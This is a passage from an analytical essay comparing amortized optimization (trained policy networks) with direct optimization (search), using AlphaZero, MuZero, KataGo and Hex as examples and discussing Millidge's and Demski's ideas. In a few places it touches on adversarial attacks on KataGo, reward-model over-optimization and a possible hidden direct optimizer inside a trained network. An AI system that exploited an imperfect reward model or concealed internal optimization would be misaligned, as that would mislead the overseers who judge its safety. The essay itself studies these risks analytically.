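With the strong penalty, the policy stays close to the network's probabilities of 80% and 20%. With the weak ones, it shifts to B, the better move. An infinite penalty would return the network's answer unchanged, which corresponds to amortized optimization. No penalty would put all the probability on B, which corresponds to direct optimization. AlphaZero falls between the two.

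Some methods that train networks without a tree search, such as MPO, use the same kind of objective. They adjust the policy toward actions with higher estimated value and penalise large changes from its previous version. AlphaZero's search does roughly the same for one position as these methods do for a whole network, which is the best available support for step 3.

If visit shares only approximate $\bar\pi$, a program that computes $\bar\pi$ exactly should do better when visits are few, and its advantage should shrink as visits increase. Grill and colleagues also tested this prediction, using a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the exact version scored significantly higher with 5 visits per move, and the two versions reached comparable scores at about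 24 visits and above. At 5 visits, most of the gain came from using $\bar\pi$ as the network's training target. The experiments covered video games and simulated robots but no board games.

### Where the approximation is weak

Grill and colleagues describe the penalty weight as decreasing with the number of visits. Their formula doesn't do this from the start. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\lambda_N}{dN} = \frac{c\,(|A| - N)}{2\sqrt{N}\,(|A| + N)^2}$$

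which is positive while there are fewer visits than legal moves. The penalty rises until the two numbers are equal and only then begins to shrink. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, it peaks at 30 visits, and it is exactly as strong after 900 visits as after one.

Small searches are a poor fit for the theory in any case. If the target policy stayed constant during the search, no visit share could end up further from it than

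$$\frac{|A| - 1}{|A| + N}$$

With 30 legal moves and AlphaZero's 800 visits, the bound is 3.5 percentage points. For the first move on a 9×9 Hex board with Jones's 64 visits, it is 55 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Jones measured the trade between training and search with 1 to 512 visits, and even at 512 the bound is 13 points. It tightens as the board fills, but the analysis still describes AlphaZero's chess search much better than it describes many of the Hex searches Jones used to measure the trade.

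Systems that share an objective can also use different procedures. The values $Q(a)$ in the formula come from evaluating the positions that each move leads to. A raw policy evaluates only the current position, so it has no such values to weigh against its prior.

Grill and colleagues also note that search can set the probability of every move independently at each node, so it can solve the problem exactly for that position, while training has to change weights that the network uses in every position. Improving play in one position can therefore make it worse in others. For example, after nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo resisted some attacks better but became weaker in ordinary play. Adding a thousand search visits on one move can't weaken the program's play in an unrelated position.

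### Changing the rules or the objective

The logarithm table failed when the demand changed, and game programs can be tested in a similar way. A direct optimizer compares moves using an objective $J$, so if a developer replaces $J$, the program's very next move can change. A policy network has no separate objective to replace. The program running it can block moves that new rules forbid, but the network's ranking of the remaining moves still comes from the old game, and changing that ranking takes more training.

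AlphaZero passes this test only in part. Suppose it needs to win the last game of a match, so the developer changes the scoring to count a draw as a loss. The search immediately applies the new score to any finished game in its tree, but it evaluates unfinished positions with a value network trained on the old scoring.

Suppose position X is a certain draw, while position Y leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. Under the old scoring, both are worth 0. Under the new scoring, X is worth $-1$ and Y is still worth 0, so the program should rate Y much higher. But if the game is too far from its end for any visit to reach a result, the network values both positions at 0, and so does the search. If 5% of the visits below X reach the draw, X's mean value falls only to $-0.05$.

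A different value network would help. If it gave separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, the program could calculate the new value from them:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \Pr(\text{win}) - \Pr(\text{draw}) - \Pr(\text{loss})$$

This gives $-1$ for X and 0 for Y without retraining. The probabilities would still be somewhat wrong, because they describe games between players who were content with a draw.

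MuZero adapts less easily to new rules than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's search gets the rules from ordinary program code, which a developer can edit. MuZero also searches on every move, but its search uses a learned model, so new rules require more training. How easily a program adapts therefore depends on which of its parts are learned, not just on whether it searches.

Amortized systems can also gain some of this flexibility. A developer could train a network on many scoring rules and supply the current rule as an input. The network could then switch immediately between rules like those in its training, but its training would again not cover a very different rule.

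### Whether a policy has a ceiling

Another reply to the interchangeability argument is that a policy network has limited capacity, while a search can always continue. The claim about capacity is true of a fixed network. Jones's network with two layers of 512 neurons has at most about 500,000 weights, or 16 million bits if each weight takes 32. A table with one bit for each arrangement of a 9×9 board would need $4 \times 10^{38}$ bits, so the network can't store an arbitrary answer for each one.

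Good moves aren't arbitrary, though. With 64 visits per move, this network played perfectly, as far as Jones's matches against MoHex could measure. The ceiling on amortization depends on how far the right moves follow patterns that a network can compress, and nobody knows this for chess or Go. The best evidence of a ceiling comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, whose larger Hex networks could not reach perfect play without more visits. A still larger network might have reached it, so their result doesn't show that amortization must always fall short of perfect play.

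In principle, a search can keep improving under certain conditions. PUCT's exploration bonus is proportional to the prior, so a move with a prior of exactly zero gets no bonus and the search could ignore it forever. Grill and colleagues assume in their proofs that every prior is positive. With positive priors, each move's bonus keeps growing until the search tries that move again, and in a finite game the search eventually finds the best move, though this can take a very long time. In five of the positions that KataGo lost to the ring attack, a billion visits were not enough.

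A developer can raise a policy network's ceiling with a larger network or a longer training run, but not during the game.

### Equal ratings and unequal choices

Two programs of equal strength can choose different moves, as the unfamiliar positions and attacks showed, so step 1 can't establish that they are the same kind of system. Different moves don't prove a difference in kind either. Leela's raw policy and the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' transformers have almost the same rating and neither builds a search tree, yet they solve quite different shares of puzzles.

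A fairer comparison keeps the objective fixed and changes only when the optimization happens. A commenter on Millidge's essay gave an example from language models. Developers train a reward model to score answers. They can then generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give a high-scoring answer in a single try, which amortizes the search for good answers.

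The reward model is imperfect, so beyond some point a higher score no longer means a better answer. According to the commenter, research on this effect found that it takes a different mathematical form for each of the two methods. If so, timing affects behaviour even when the objective is identical, which is a problem for step 4. The finding concerns familiar kinds of prompts, and the commenter wanted a similar study of unfamiliar ones, where an imperfect reward model could steer both methods toward bad answers.

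A single score also doesn't show how much search produced it. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, based on a talk by the poker and language-model researcher Noam Brown, recommends considering reasoning systems' accuracy together with the compute they used, including the number of search nodes. Two programs can have the same rating even if one has used all the search it can and the other could still improve with more time to search.

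### Whether training can produce a direct optimizer

Several commenters disputed Millidge's distinction. In his postscript he had argued that current networks are unlikely to contain powerful direct optimizers, because one evaluation has a fixed number of steps and cannot branch. One commenter thought this too confident, because feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once, are a large and varied class, and nobody has ruled out that some of them perform direct optimization. The commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest that they do something close to search internally. Another replied that learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour without search.

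The chess evidence does not fully support either of these views. Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but nobody has shown that it compares lines of play by how they end.

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), the forum writer DragonGod's summary of Millidge's essay, treated direct and amortized optimizers as the ends of a spectrum. A commenter there objected that a language model also takes a maximum when it always picks its most probable next word. This is true but doesn't make the model a direct optimizer in any useful sense, because it takes the maximum over probabilities the network has already produced and has no separate objective that a developer could replace.

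The same commenter had a stronger objection. A learning system that can run either a standard search algorithm or a random procedure, and that learns from data which works better, would learn to run the search. It would then be both a product of training and a direct optimizer. The example is artificial, as the commenter admits, but it shows that a system can be both amortized and direct, because "amortized" describes where its answers came from and "direct" describes how it produces one now.

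Millidge accepts that training could create a hidden direct optimizer, and that people might then overestimate how safe the system is. One critic thought this possibility too important to leave to a postscript. The critic also thought Millidge had confused how today's networks happen to generalise with what any trained model must be like.

### What unlimited self-play would change

Millidge's claim about unlimited compute assumes that the training data stay the same. A commenter pointed out that a developer with unlimited compute would use it to generate more data. In self-play, the amortized player could then encounter every situation its exploration allows, including any undesirable solution that a search would have found. To keep such solutions out, someone would have to inspect and prune an unlimited dataset, which might be as hard as restricting the search.

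The objection seems right for AlphaZero. Its training targets improve as the network does, so they set no fixed limit on what it can learn. With enough exploration and a network large enough to store the results, unlimited self-play could lead to the same perfect moves as an unlimited search. The difference in limits that Millidge describes does hold for Ruoss and colleagues' transformers, because their Stockfish labels are fixed. The difference therefore depends on whether a system learns from fixed data or through self-play, rather than on whether it uses a network or a search.

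With finite compute, though, self-play covers only a tiny fraction of positions, and KataGo still misjudged rings after an enormous number of games. These gaps also weaken Millidge's hope that developers can characterise an amortized system before they deploy it. Another commenter asked him why scaling laws measured on familiar data should predict errors on unfamiliar data. KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack, so scaling laws measured on those games would not have predicted it.

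### Demski's distinction between selection and control

Abram Demski (2019) made a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it, and try again, and only its final output counts. A typical example is an algorithm that tests many settings of a neural network's weights. A control process gets only one path, so every adjustment counts. A guided missile, for example, can't fly one route, see where it lands, and then choose another.

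Demski classifies a chess program as a controller because it plays each game once and can't take a move back. But the program contains a selection process, its search, which considers many moves before the program commits to one. He adds that a clever search also contains a controller, because each evaluation uses processing power and the search has to choose well what to evaluate next. AlphaZero's training adds another selection process, for a total of four levels.

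| Process | What it chooses | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Network weights | Selection | Only the final network matters |
| Playing a game | Moves | Control | A move is final |
| Searching a position | The move to play | Selection | The search can return to any move |
| Directing the search | The next line to visit | Control | A wasted visit is gone |

A raw policy has only the first two levels. The raw policy and AlphaZero are both controllers in Demski's sense, but Millidge's distinction depends on whether the controller contains a selection process while it plays. The two distinctions therefore don't coincide, although one commenter equated them.

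Demski considered whether the real difference between selection and control is timing. Selection would be offline, so poor intermediate results would do no harm, and control would be online, so every result would count. He thought this was the best definition he had, but natural selection is a counterexample, because it is a selection process that acts on living organisms whose successes and failures are real. The counterexample is a problem for step 3, which treats timing as the only difference between training and search.

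Demski closes by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A game program calls for both, since we can predict its results against a human by treating it as a controller and asking how good its moves are, but to understand why it chose a move, we look at its search as a selection among options. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the matter, but his suggestion fits AlphaZero better than putting the whole program in one class.

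### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Several of the differences Millidge draws between amortized and direct optimizers are matters of degree. The prior's influence fades gradually as visits accumulate. Both search and training have diminishing returns. Search also depends on past data to some degree, since it inherits many of its network's blind spots and corrects them only slowly.

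Three differences are sharper:

- **Use of extra time.** A search can revise its choice when it gets more time. A raw policy has finished after one evaluation.
- **Reach of a correction.** A search changes the answer for the position in front of it. A training step changes weights that affect every position.
- **A replaceable objective.** A developer can edit an objective or a set of rules that exists as a separate part of the program. What the network has absorbed takes training to change.

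All three apply to procedures, and AlphaZero combines both kinds of procedure, so the program as a whole doesn't belong to a single kind. By the third, even one search can be partly each kind, as when AlphaZero scores finished games by a new rule and unfinished ones by the old rule.

For safety, asking about these properties is therefore more useful than asking about the label. In chess, the developer wants exactly what the objective rewards, which is winning, and more search usually helps. If the objective were wrong, more search would tend to make AlphaZero's moves serve the wrong objective better. A raw policy trained on the same objective would already reflect the mistake, but extra time would not change its move.
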